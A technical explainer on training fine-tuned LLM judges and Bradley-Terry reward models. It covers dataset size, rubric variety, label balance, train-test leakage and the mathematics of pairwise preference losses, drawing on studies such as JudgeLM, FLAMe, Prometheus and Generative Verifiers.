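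The trained judge also learned to write its own reference answers. In one example, a solution to a problem about tennis balls added x, x and x/2 and got 3x/2. Although the judge's input contained no expected answer, it wrote its own "Expected Answer" for that step, found the correct sum of 2.5x, and rejected the solution.

A filter that checks only verdicts can miss faulty reasoning, as another of the judge's rationales shows. The judge correctly rejected a solution that said a customer should get three scoops of ice cream, but its own working reached a total of six scoops and then gave the answer as four. This rationale would pass the filter because its verdict is right.

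### JudgeLM: what 100,000 GPT-4 labels bought in 2023

JudgeLM remains a useful test of dataset size, although its base models and teacher are long out of date. Zhu and colleagues drew 105,000 questions from four public collections of instructions and conversations. They gathered answers from 11 open models, paired them at random, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores, once with a reference answer and once without. They used 100,000 of the questions to fine-tune Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and kept 5,000 for testing.

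They then varied the number of training examples. The figures are agreement with GPT-4 when the judge had no reference answer:

| Training examples | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| 30,000 | 81.4% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% |

The 7B model gained 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points each time its training data roughly tripled. The last increase required 70,000 more labels, which cost about $2,800 at four cents each. Using a larger model helped more than adding data. The 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples beat the 7B judge trained on 100,000, though it costs more to run.

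Zhu and colleagues also tried three ways of getting more out of the same labels. One of them, swap augmentation, adds a copy of an example with the two answers and their scores in reverse order. For a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples, this raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

Reference support adds reference answers to the training inputs, and reference drop leaves them out of a random selection of examples. For the same small judge, agreement with GPT-4 was:

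| References in training | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Always | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| In some examples | 76.9% | 80.4% |

A judge trained only on examples without reference answers did worse when it was given one. Training on a mix of examples with and without them solved this, and is the obvious choice for a judge that will have references for only some questions.

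The final JudgeLM models used all three techniques. When tested without references, they agreed with GPT-4 slightly less often than models trained without the techniques (81.1% compared with 83.7% for the 7B size, and 89.0% compared with 90.1% for the 33B size). But they more often gave the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, and they could use references.

The 33B judge was also more consistent than its teacher, giving the same verdict in both answer orders 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. A judge doesn't have to inherit its teacher's bias if developers know how verdicts should behave, and in this case they know that swapping two answers should never change which one is judged better. A teacher's bias toward confident prose has no equally simple correction.

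A judge's agreement with its teacher is also a poor guide to its agreement with people. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, the 33B judge matched the human labels 75.2% of the time, while its teacher, GPT-4, matched them 66.5%. The judge may have done better because training averaged out some of GPT-4's random errors.

### Many tasks or many rubrics

JudgeLM learned only to compare two answers for general quality. Judges that have to follow unfamiliar instructions need more varied data, which researchers have supplied in two ways.

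FLAMe's training data covers 102 tasks, including rating summaries, spotting buggy code, finding unsupported claims and choosing the safer answer. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2-24B on all of them together, limiting the sampling weight of very large datasets so that these wouldn't crowd out the rest. LLM-AggreFact tests whether a model can tell if a document fully supports a claim. Training raised accuracy on this benchmark from 54.8% to 81.1%, compared with 80.6% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the improvement over the base model shows that human labels gathered for many different purposes can train one judge.

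The judge trained on less than a fifth of the 5.3 million judgements collected, because training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples, or 960,000 examples in total. A version called FLAMe-Opt-RM used only 40,000 examples and scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 86.0% for the original.

Finding those 40,000 examples took a lot of computation, however. Vu and colleagues took a partly trained judge and trained it further on each task separately, for up to 3,000 steps, to see which tasks helped. For 102 tasks, that is up to 306,000 steps, ten times as many as in FLAMe's full training. They also used RewardBench itself to choose the mixture, so the 87.0% isn't an independent test result. On HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, the specialised version scored 35.9%, below the original's 48.4%.

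The variety in Prometheus's training data comes from its rubrics. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5. The resulting 100,000 answers, each with feedback, were split equally among the five scores. Each answer was labeled with the score GPT-4 was aiming for, so an answer meant to earn a 2 would be labeled 2 even if it deserved a 3.

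*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) turned the same answers into pairwise data. The five answers to each instruction make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher existing score was labelled as better, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two.

They then fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the pointwise data and another on the pairwise data, and merged the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average:

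θ_merged = α θ_pointwise + (1 − α) θ_pairwise

DARE-Linear worked best of the six merging methods they tried. It deletes a random share of each copy's weight changes and scales up the rest before merging the copies. They report that the merged judge handled both formats and outperformed judges trained on one format or on both together.

### A few hundred examples for one criterion

Many developers need a judge for a single question, such as whether a passage supports a claim, and have only hundreds of labelled examples. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., October 2026) tests a way to train a better judge from so few examples.

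In small pointwise datasets, answers to different questions differ in topic, length and tone as well as in whether they meet the criterion, so a label alone doesn't show the model which difference mattered. Zangooei and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a second answer to each question, intended to get the opposite label. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, compared the two answers in both orders. If it didn't choose the expected answer both times, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another, up to a fixed number of attempts. Between 85% and 99% of the original answers, depending on the criterion, were successfully paired.

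One study trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria. The pointwise training sets, with one answer per row, had 792 to 1,400 rows. Each labelled answer appeared twice with different rationales, so there were 396 to 700 distinct answers per criterion. Adding pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, brought the totals to between 1,538 and 2,684 rows. In the tests, every judge saw one answer at a time.

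The results are macro-F1 scores averaged over the six criteria. The F1 score for "Yes" combines the share of a judge's "Yes" verdicts that are correct with the share of true "Yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No".

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (prompted Qwen3-8B) | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Pointwise and pairwise judges, merged | 86.6 |
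| Pointwise only | 87.9 |
| Pointwise and pairwise data together | 90.4 |

Ordinary labelled answers gave 13.4 points of the improvement, and the extra pairs added 2.5. The pairs helped most with detecting hallucinations (4.7 points) and least with detecting safety leakage, meaning harmful or offensive content (0.9 points).

Some of those 2.5 points may come from longer training. Every version went through its data four times, and the combined dataset was about twice as large, so the model trained on it got about twice as many updates. A fairer comparison would give the pointwise judge the same number of updates. Each version was also trained only once, so the reported variation measures how much results change when judging is repeated and leaves out any differences between training runs.

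The pairs are also less closely matched than the method intends. In one example, the question is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives instructions, while the new one is a refusal that offers safety advice and is about 50% longer. A judge could tell the two apart by learning what refusals look like, which wouldn't help it judge a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

The best prompted model in the comparison, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6, which is 11.8 points below the fine-tuned judge. One criterion, whether a text reads as AI-written, inflates that gap. GPT-5.6 scored 35.9 on it, barely above the 33.3 a judge would get by always giving the same verdict. The labels for this criterion came from a majority vote of five language models, so the low score may mean that GPT-5.6 applied a different standard. Without this criterion, GPT-5.6 is the best prompted model,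 and the fine-tuned judge leads it by 9.5 points. The fine-tuned judge had learned each dataset's standard from examples, while the prompted models had only the written instructions.

### Why did merging lose this time?

Merging beat joint training for Prometheus 2 and lost on all six criteria here. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference through curvature, which measures how quickly a loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. Suppose a weight has a best value of θ₁ for pointwise judging and θ₂ for pairwise judging, with curvatures h₁ and h₂, and pointwise examples make up a share w of the data. Joint training then settles near

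θ = (w h₁ θ₁ + (1 − w) h₂ θ₂) / (w h₁ + (1 − w) h₂)

Let θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1 and w = 0.5. If the pointwise loss is nine times as sharply curved as the pairwise loss, joint training sets the weight to 0.1, close to the value that pointwise judging needs. An equal merge sets it to 0.5 whatever the curvatures are. Merging moves every weight the same fraction of the way from θ₁ to θ₂, while joint training can set some weights closer to the pointwise value and others closer to the pairwise value.

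Merging has an advantage when the two judges make unrelated errors, because averaging cancels some of them. Zangooei and colleagues argue that this is why merging won for Prometheus 2, whose pointwise and pairwise data they describe as separate. But Prometheus 2's pairs come from the same instructions and answers as its pointwise data, so the explanation doesn't fit well. A difference in the kind of pair is a more likely explanation. Two Prometheus answers with different scores can differ in many ways, whereas the answers in the newer method's pairs are meant to differ only in what the criterion is about.

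### Label balance and leaked questions

Balanced training labels give a judge more to gain from reading the cited passage. Suppose 90% of the search assistant's citations are sound. A judge that ignores the passage and always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33. On evenly balanced data, the lowest average loss it could get without reading the passage is 0.69. Prometheus's training data is balanced, with 20,000 answers for each score, and so is Prometheus 2's, with 100,000 pairs for each verdict. If the label proportions are different in use, the probabilities of a judge trained on balanced data need correcting, as with *Generative Verifiers*.

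Equal counts of each label don't help if the label correlates with something irrelevant. If every unsupported claim in the data came from an older model, the judge could learn to recognise that model's style, and would then be unreliable on a newer model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of the two answers in every counterfactual pair, but always choosing its answer would be right only about half the time, because half of the original answers met the criterion and half didn't.

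Leakage between training and test data makes a judge look better than it is. One of the six criteria in the counterfactual study uses TruthfulQA, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. Zangooei and colleagues split the data by answer, so a question could appear in training with one answer and in the test with the other. A judge that has memorized the correct answer can then reject the other by elimination. Splitting by question would have prevented this, though the leak may have made little difference because the prompt for this criterion includes a reference answer, which provides much of the same information.

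Large training collections can overlap with benchmarks in less obvious ways. Vu and colleagues left out one part of RewardBench because they had trained FLAMe on three of the four datasets in that part. For another benchmark, they trained on comparisons of summaries and tested on ratings from the same dataset, so some of the same summaries may appear in both.

A judge can also score misleadingly well on a test set made the same way as its training data, even if the two sets share no questions. The larger Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.898 with GPT-4's on a test set built like its training data. On FLASK, a separate benchmark, the correlation was 0.659 with a later version of GPT-4 and 0.555 with people. For the citation checker, the safest split is by document, so that no passage used in training appears in the test.

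### How many examples are enough?

Published judges differ enormously in the amount of data they use:

| Judge | What it evaluates | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual judges (2026) | One yes-or-no criterion each | 396–700 labelled answers, expanded to 1,538–2,684 rows |
| JudgeLM (2023) | General quality of two answers | 3,500–100,000 pairs |
| Prometheus (2023) | One answer against a custom rubric | 100,000 answers |
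| FLAMe (2024) | 102 different tasks | 960,000 examples, drawn from 5.3 million |

No experiment has varied the amount of data across all these tasks with the same base model, so the general minimum is unknown. A few hundred labelled answers greatly improved a capable 2025 model on narrow criteria. A judge that must apply any rubric a user writes needs far more variety, but nobody has shown that Prometheus needed all 100,000 answers.

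The starting model matters at least as much as the amount of data. JudgeLM's comparison of sizes is evidence for this, and FLAMe shows how little data a model may need once it has learned to judge. Vu and colleagues trained the finished judge for another 50 steps, or about 400 examples, on four datasets it had already seen. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.2% to 75.7% on hard chat questions but fell from 94.7% to 92.2% on ordinary chat, so even brief training can improve a judge on one kind of question and make it worse on another.

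Row counts can also be misleading because rows are often not independent. The 100,000 Prometheus answers come from 20,000 instructions, and the maths solutions in *Generative Verifiers* come from about 7,200 problems. *Generative Verifiers* found that more solutions per problem helped, up to 32, the most it tested. It didn't compare this with adding the same number of solutions from new problems, which would probably teach the judge more.

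Developers can check whether more training data would help on their own task by training on a quarter, half and all of their examples and seeing whether accuracy is still rising. The test set needs to be large enough to detect the difference. With 500 test claims and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a gain of one or two points from doubling the training data could easily be chance.

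## How does a Bradley-Terry reward model differ?

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which one answer is marked as the winner. It is based on a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item i has a strength pᵢ > 0, and that i beats j with probability

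P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so that the score rᵢ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a larger lead gives a probability closer to 1.

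*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes what must be true of human reviewers for this formula to hold. Each answer must have one fixed quality. Each reviewer adds a separate personal bias to each answer's quality and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve is almost the same. For a lead of 0.8 and the same spread of biases, Thurstone's model gives a probability of 0.67 and Bradley-Terry gives 0.69. The assumption that a single number can describe an answer's quality matters more than the choice of distribution.

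The original Bradley-Terry model fits a separate score for each item. This suits Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous language models. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models from over 1.7 million votes, or about 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, and the answers that need scoring later aren't in the dataset. A reward model therefore has to predict an answer's score from the text.

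### One pair, worked through

The last layer of an ordinary language model takes the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and turns it into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A Bradley-Terry reward model has a much smaller layer in its place, called a scalar head. It turns the hidden state h at the last token into a single score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has only 4,097 weights. The model reads the prompt x with the chosen answer y_c, then separately reads the same prompt with the rejected answer y_r. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins:

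L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose the prompt contains the passage about coffee drinkers. A reviewer prefers the claim "Coffee drinkers in the study had fewer strokes" to "Coffee prevents strokes", and the model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the reviewer's preference is σ(0.8) = 0.690 and the loss is −ln 0.690 = 0.371.

The derivative of the loss is −(1 − P) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − P) with respect to the rejected one. Gradient descent therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength, set by the gradient weight 1 − P, which is 0.310 here.

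| Chosen score | Rejected score | Probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 11.2 | 10.4 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |

Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently have little effect on training, while pairs it orders wrongly have a large effect. A pair's weight never reaches zero, so a slightly wider gap between the two responses' scores always lowers the loss. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

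The loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the preferred answer's score and the other answer's score, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. Lambert gives the example of answers rated 5 and 2, which have a margin of 3. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, this margin raises the loss from 0.371 to 2.305 and the gradient weight from 0.310 to 0.900. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as training was scaled up.

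### Why a high score may not mean a good answer

The last row of the table adds 10 to both scores of the first row, and nothing else changes. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a model that scores good answers around 1 can have the same loss as one that scores them around 11. The constant b in the scalar head also cancels out, so this loss never trains it. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the difference and raises the probability from 0.690 to 0.832.

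Because the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, a model could add 10 to the score of every answer to one question and subtract 5 from the score of every answer to another without changing the loss. Scores for different questions are therefore comparable only to the extent that the network happens to treat similar texts alike. This is harmless in best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same question. But a citation checker that flags every claim that scores below a fixed threshold could be too strict with some passages and too lenient with others.

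### Comparison with a "Yes" or "No" judge

A pointwise judge also computes a score in effect, s, which is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If those are the only likely tokens, the probability of "Yes" is σ(s). Supervised fine-tuning is then ordinary binary classification, with a loss of −log σ(s) for a supported claim and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an unsupported one.

Suppose s is 1.2 for the supported coffee claim and 0.4 for the unsupported one. The judge gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.769 and 0.599, so it ranks the claims correctly but accepts both. The two losses add up to 1.176, of which the unsupported claim contributes 0.913. Adding 10 to both scores raises the total to 10.4, but it would not change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores. For the judge, a score of zero always means a "Yes" probability of 0.5, and training pushes the scores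 of unsupported claims below zero.

Developers need an absolute label for every answer to get that zero point. This is fairly easy in citation checking, where reviewers can rule on one claim at a time. With essays or advice, people may find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than whether either is good enough. Developers can turn absolute labels into pairs by matching accepted answers with rejected ones, but they can't recover absolute labels from pairs.

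A scalar head alone does not distinguish a Bradley-Terry reward model from a fine-tuned judge. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which have a scalar head but, like a "Yes" or "No" judge, learn from independent correct-or-incorrect labels. A model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r) is still a Bradley-Terry model, even though its labels came from an answer key.

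### Comparison with an "A" or "B" judge

A pairwise judge looks even more like a Bradley-Terry model. If "A" and "B" are the only likely tokens, its loss when the first answer is better is

L = −log σ(z_A − z_B)

where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two letters. The formula is the same, but z_A isn't a score for the first answer. Both logits come from a single prompt that contains both answers, so replacing the second answer can change z_A as well as z_B.

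A Bradley-Terry model scores each answer without seeing the other. Swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score difference, so a probability of 0.690 for the answer listed first becomes exactly 0.310 for the answer that replaces it. A pairwise judge reads both answers together, so each order is a different text, and its design doesn't guarantee that the two verdicts agree. But it can compare the answers directly. If they give different dates for the same event, the judge can detect the conflict and examine it, while a model that sees one answer at a time may miss the problem. A "Yes" or "No" judge also scores answers separately, so order doesn't affect it either, but it can't compare the answers directly.

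*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of order by running the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging each answer's probability of winning. If the judge gives an answer 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, its score is 0.575, and the other answer's score is 0.425.

They also derive a link between the two kinds of training. With label smoothing, the target for the correct letter is 1 − ε instead of 1, and the wrong letter gets the remaining ε. Writing Δ for z_A − z_B, the loss is

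L = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Since log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, this simplifies to

L = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

The first term has the Bradley-Terry form, and the second penalises a wide gap. With ε = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Without smoothing, a wider gap would always lower the loss.

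Wang and colleagues conclude that both methods train a language model to rank pairs. This is true of the form of the loss, but the form is the same without label smoothing (ε = 0), so smoothing adds only the penalty. The algebra also doesn't turn z_A and z_B into separate scores for the two answers. Adding label smoothing to an ordinary pairwise judge had little effect, raising its average on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 78.8% to 79.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues' full method scored 85.1% and 83.6%, but it also includes a first stage in which the model learns to write pairs of answers.

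### Verdicts that go round in a circle

Because a pairwise judge handles each pair as a new case, its verdicts may not fit together. Suppose it says that answer X beats Y with probability 0.6, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.6. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this. A probability of 0.6 requires a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the scores would have to satisfy

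r_X − r_Y = 0.405, r_Y − r_Z = 0.405, r_Z − r_X = 0.405

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 1.216. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these preferences fits them best when it gives all three answers the same score, and therefore gives every pair a probability of 0.5. If it had been trained on only the first two comparisons, its scores would imply that X beats Z with probability 0.692.

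Cycles like this don't always come from careless judging. Five reviewers could produce the same probabilities with perfectly consistent rankings:

| Reviewer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 5 | Z | Y | X |

Suppose three people in a group of five prefer X to Y, three prefer Y to Z, and three prefer Z to X. A pairwise judge can describe the group's preferences accurately, but a Bradley-Terry model can't.

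An accurate description doesn't help much in choosing an answer, though. In a knockout tournament among these three, the answer left out of the first match always wins. Wang and colleagues rank longer lists by comparing every answer with one randomly chosen reference answer, which gets a score of 0.5. This guarantees a ranking, but in a cycle the winner depends on the reference. Z comes first if the reference is X, X if it is Y, and Y if it is Z. Developers who need a single best answer may prefer a model that cannot produce cycles, provided it is usually right about which answers are good.

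### What each kind of model can express

| | Bradley-Terry reward model | "Yes" or "No" judge | "A" or "B" judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training label | Better of two answers | Whether one answer is acceptable | Better of two answers |
| Order of answers can matter | No | No | Yes |
| Cycles | Impossible | Impossible when ranking by one score per answer | Possible |
| Ties | Nearly equal scores | Same verdict for both answers | Needs a third verdict |
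| Absolute quality | No | Yes | No |
| Changing criteria | Only if the prompt and training data include them | Through the instructions | Through the instructions |
| Explanation | Not in the standard design | Optional | Optional |

A Bradley-Terry probability of 0.5 can mean that all the reviewers find two answers equally good, or that half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. A judge with a separate verdict for ties can distinguish these cases, as long as its training labels do. The MT-Bench prompt that Lambert reprints uses "C" for a tie.

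A model's ability to apply different criteria depends on its training as well as its design. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter. Reviewers who care about accuracy will choose differently from reviewers who care about length. If the prompt doesn't state the criterion, the training data contains contradictory labels for the same pair, and the model can do no better than predict a probability between them. A Bradley-Terry model can also take a criterion as input, but like a fine-tuned judge, it needs training examples labelled under many different criteria.

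A judge can write a rationale before its verdict, as *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) describes, but a model that outputs a scalar score can also write one first. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists CLoud, which critiques an answer before scoring the answer with a separate head.

### Does selecting answers require Bradley-Terry?

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so cubing every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the same answer at the top. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for this purpose only has to rank answers correctly and does not need to learn accurate win probabilities.

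An alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is to split up the pairs and train an ordinary classifier on single answers, labeling every winner 1 and every loser 0. The classifier's logit then serves as the score. A Bradley-Terry model estimates how likely one answer is to beat another specific answer, whereas the classifier estimates how likely an answer is to beat whichever opponent it meets. If all answers face opponents from the same pool, better answers win more often, so the classifier's scores preserve the ranking. But the classifier will underrate strong answers if they mostly face other strong answers.

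A claim that beats a worse claim gets a 1 even if the passage supports neither, so these labels don't train the classifier to judge absolute quality.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels instead of human reviewers, and the researchers made between 5% and 38% of these labels wrong. They trained small reward models on embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent each prompt and answer. Each small model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model scored the choice.

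The classifiers generally did better, with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The agreement rate on MT-Bench suggests that about 10% of human chat preferences are wrong. If so, real data would be close to the error rate at which the two methods perform equally well. The experiments show that a useful ranking doesn't require the Bradley-Terry loss. They are weaker evidence about which method to choose, because the label errors were simulated and the reward models weren't whole fine-tuned language models.

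Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. This worked better than the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. It would also limit how freely the scores for one prompt could all shift up or down together. But the simulated reviewer could score any answer on the same scale, while a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a poem is better than a proof.

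The argument that only the order matters is also less convincing when the scores train a policy, because training algorithms average rewards. Suppose one style of answer always scores 1, while another scores 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. The first style has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.9. Replacing each score r with exp(r) keeps every answer in the same order, but the averages become 2.72 and 3.52, so training would now favour the second style.

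### Bradley-Terry as a special case

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general assumption, which is that the quality of an answer is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. The chosen answer wins if a random draw S_c from its distribution exceeds a random draw S_r from the rejected answer's distribution:

P(chosen wins) = P(S_c > S_r)

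If the difference S_c − S_r follows a logistic distribution with mean r_c − r_r and scale 1, the probability that S_c exceeds S_r is σ(r_c − r_r), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Assuming a different distribution for the difference gives a different preference model.

The version that the paper tests uses whole-number scores from 1 to 9 and takes their probabilities from the language model's ordinary number tokens, so it needs no scalar head. It reads one answer at a time, like a pointwise judge, but learns from pairs. A shorter scale shows how this works:

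| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rejected answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The chosen answer wins if it scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, or if it scores 3 and the rejected answer scores 1 or 2. The probability of a win is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the loss is −ln 0.63 = 0.462. The probability of a tie is 0.26, and the rejected answer wins with probability 0.11. A Bradley-Terry model has no separate probability for a tie.

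Training on pairs alone doesn't determine what scores from 1 to 9 mean in absolute terms. The loss is zero if the model is certain of a 3 for the chosen answer and a 1 for the rejected one, but also if it is certain of a 9 and a 7. The paper's remedy is to label some answers as bad, normal or good, and train the model to put its probability on 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers selected by experts, the model trained on pairs alone generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. Adding the quality labels pushed most scores towards the two ends of the scale.

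According to the paper, the more general model can handle disagreement among reviewers, since a distribution can have more than one peak. The model can even represent cyclic preferences. Suppose answer X is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, Y to score 1, 6 or 8, and Z to score 3, 5 or 7. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. In use, however, the model ranks answers by their expected scores, which are all 5 here, so the three answers tie.

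The extra flexibility improved results modestly. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead lowered its benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. In a separate test on role-playing answers with a 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinal method scored 64.3 overall, against 63.5 for Bradley-Terry and 64.2 for Bradley-Terry with a margin.

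## Which is more accurate, a fine-tuned judge or a Bradley-Terry reward model?

A fine-tuned judge and a Bradley-Terry reward model are about equally accurate when they learn from the same examples and the judge gives its verdict without a rationale. Judges that write a rationale first can be more accurate, especially on maths and on answers with subtle errors, but they can take hundreds of times as long.

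### What should a fair comparison hold fixed?

A fair comparison between a fine-tuned judge and a reward model uses the same base model, training examples, source of labels and inference budget, which is the computation spent on each verdict. Suppose the developers of the citation checker find that a published judge scores five points higher than a published reward model. If the judge has 70 billion parameters and the reward model has 8 billion, the developers have learned little about which design is better. The inference budget matters too, because a judge that averages over 32 rationales uses far more computation than a scalar head that processes the answer once.

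Three studies meet these conditions to different degrees. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the model produces its score and the loss that trains it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang and colleagues) uses the same solutions for both kinds of model, but its best judge writes 32 rationales per solution. Its baseline is also a classifier trained with binary cross-entropy on solutions labelled individually as correct or incorrect, not a Bradley-Terry model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its judges with a reward model built on the same base model but trained on about a thousand times as much data.

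The last two columns give the baseline's result first and the judge's second, in per cent:

| Study | Base model | Training data | Baseline | Judge's rationales | Familiar or easier data | Shifted or harder data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, chat | Six models, 1–8B | 2,000 pairs | Bradley-Terry | None | 75.2 / 71.4 | Reworded: 66.5 / 66.6. Maths and code: 62.1 / 61.6 |
| Razin and colleagues, maths | The same six | 1,000 pairs | Bradley-Terry | None | 97.1 / 97.9 | Other maths: 98.8 / 91.8. Chat and code: 50.5 / 56.3 |
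| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma | Solutions to about 7,200 problems | Binary classifier | 32 per solution | Elementary maths: 90.6 / 91.1 | Abstract algebra: 50.0 / 53.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20 million annotations (baseline), 20,000 pairs (judge) | Scalar reward model | One per verdict | RewardBench: 93.7 / 91.9 | JudgeBench: 73.4 / 72.4 |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues are the share of problems solved with best-of-N selection. The others are the share of pairs judged correctly.

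### The same pairs and no rationales

Razin and colleagues trained each of six small chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families both as a Bradley-Terry reward model and as a judge. They used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat preferences, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The Bradley-Terry model had a scalar head. The judge followed the simplest method in *Generative Verifiers*, with "Yes" as the target for every chosen answer and "No" for every rejected one. Both needed only one pass through the model.

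For the tests, they kept back 200 chat pairs and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all the answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. Another 600 pairs came from two maths datasets and one of computer code. The results, averaged over the six models, were:

| Test pairs | Bradley-Terry | "Yes" or "No" judge | Implicit reward |
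|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 66.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 67.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths from RewardBench | 51.3% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| Maths from RewardMATH | 59.4% | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| Code from RewardBench | 75.4% | 78.6% | 83.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model's clearest advantage over the judge is 3.8 percentage points on chat pairs in their original wording. Some of that difference may be chance, because it amounts to fewer than eight of 200 pairs and all six base models were tested on the same pairs. On reworded and translated answers, the two are equally accurate on average.

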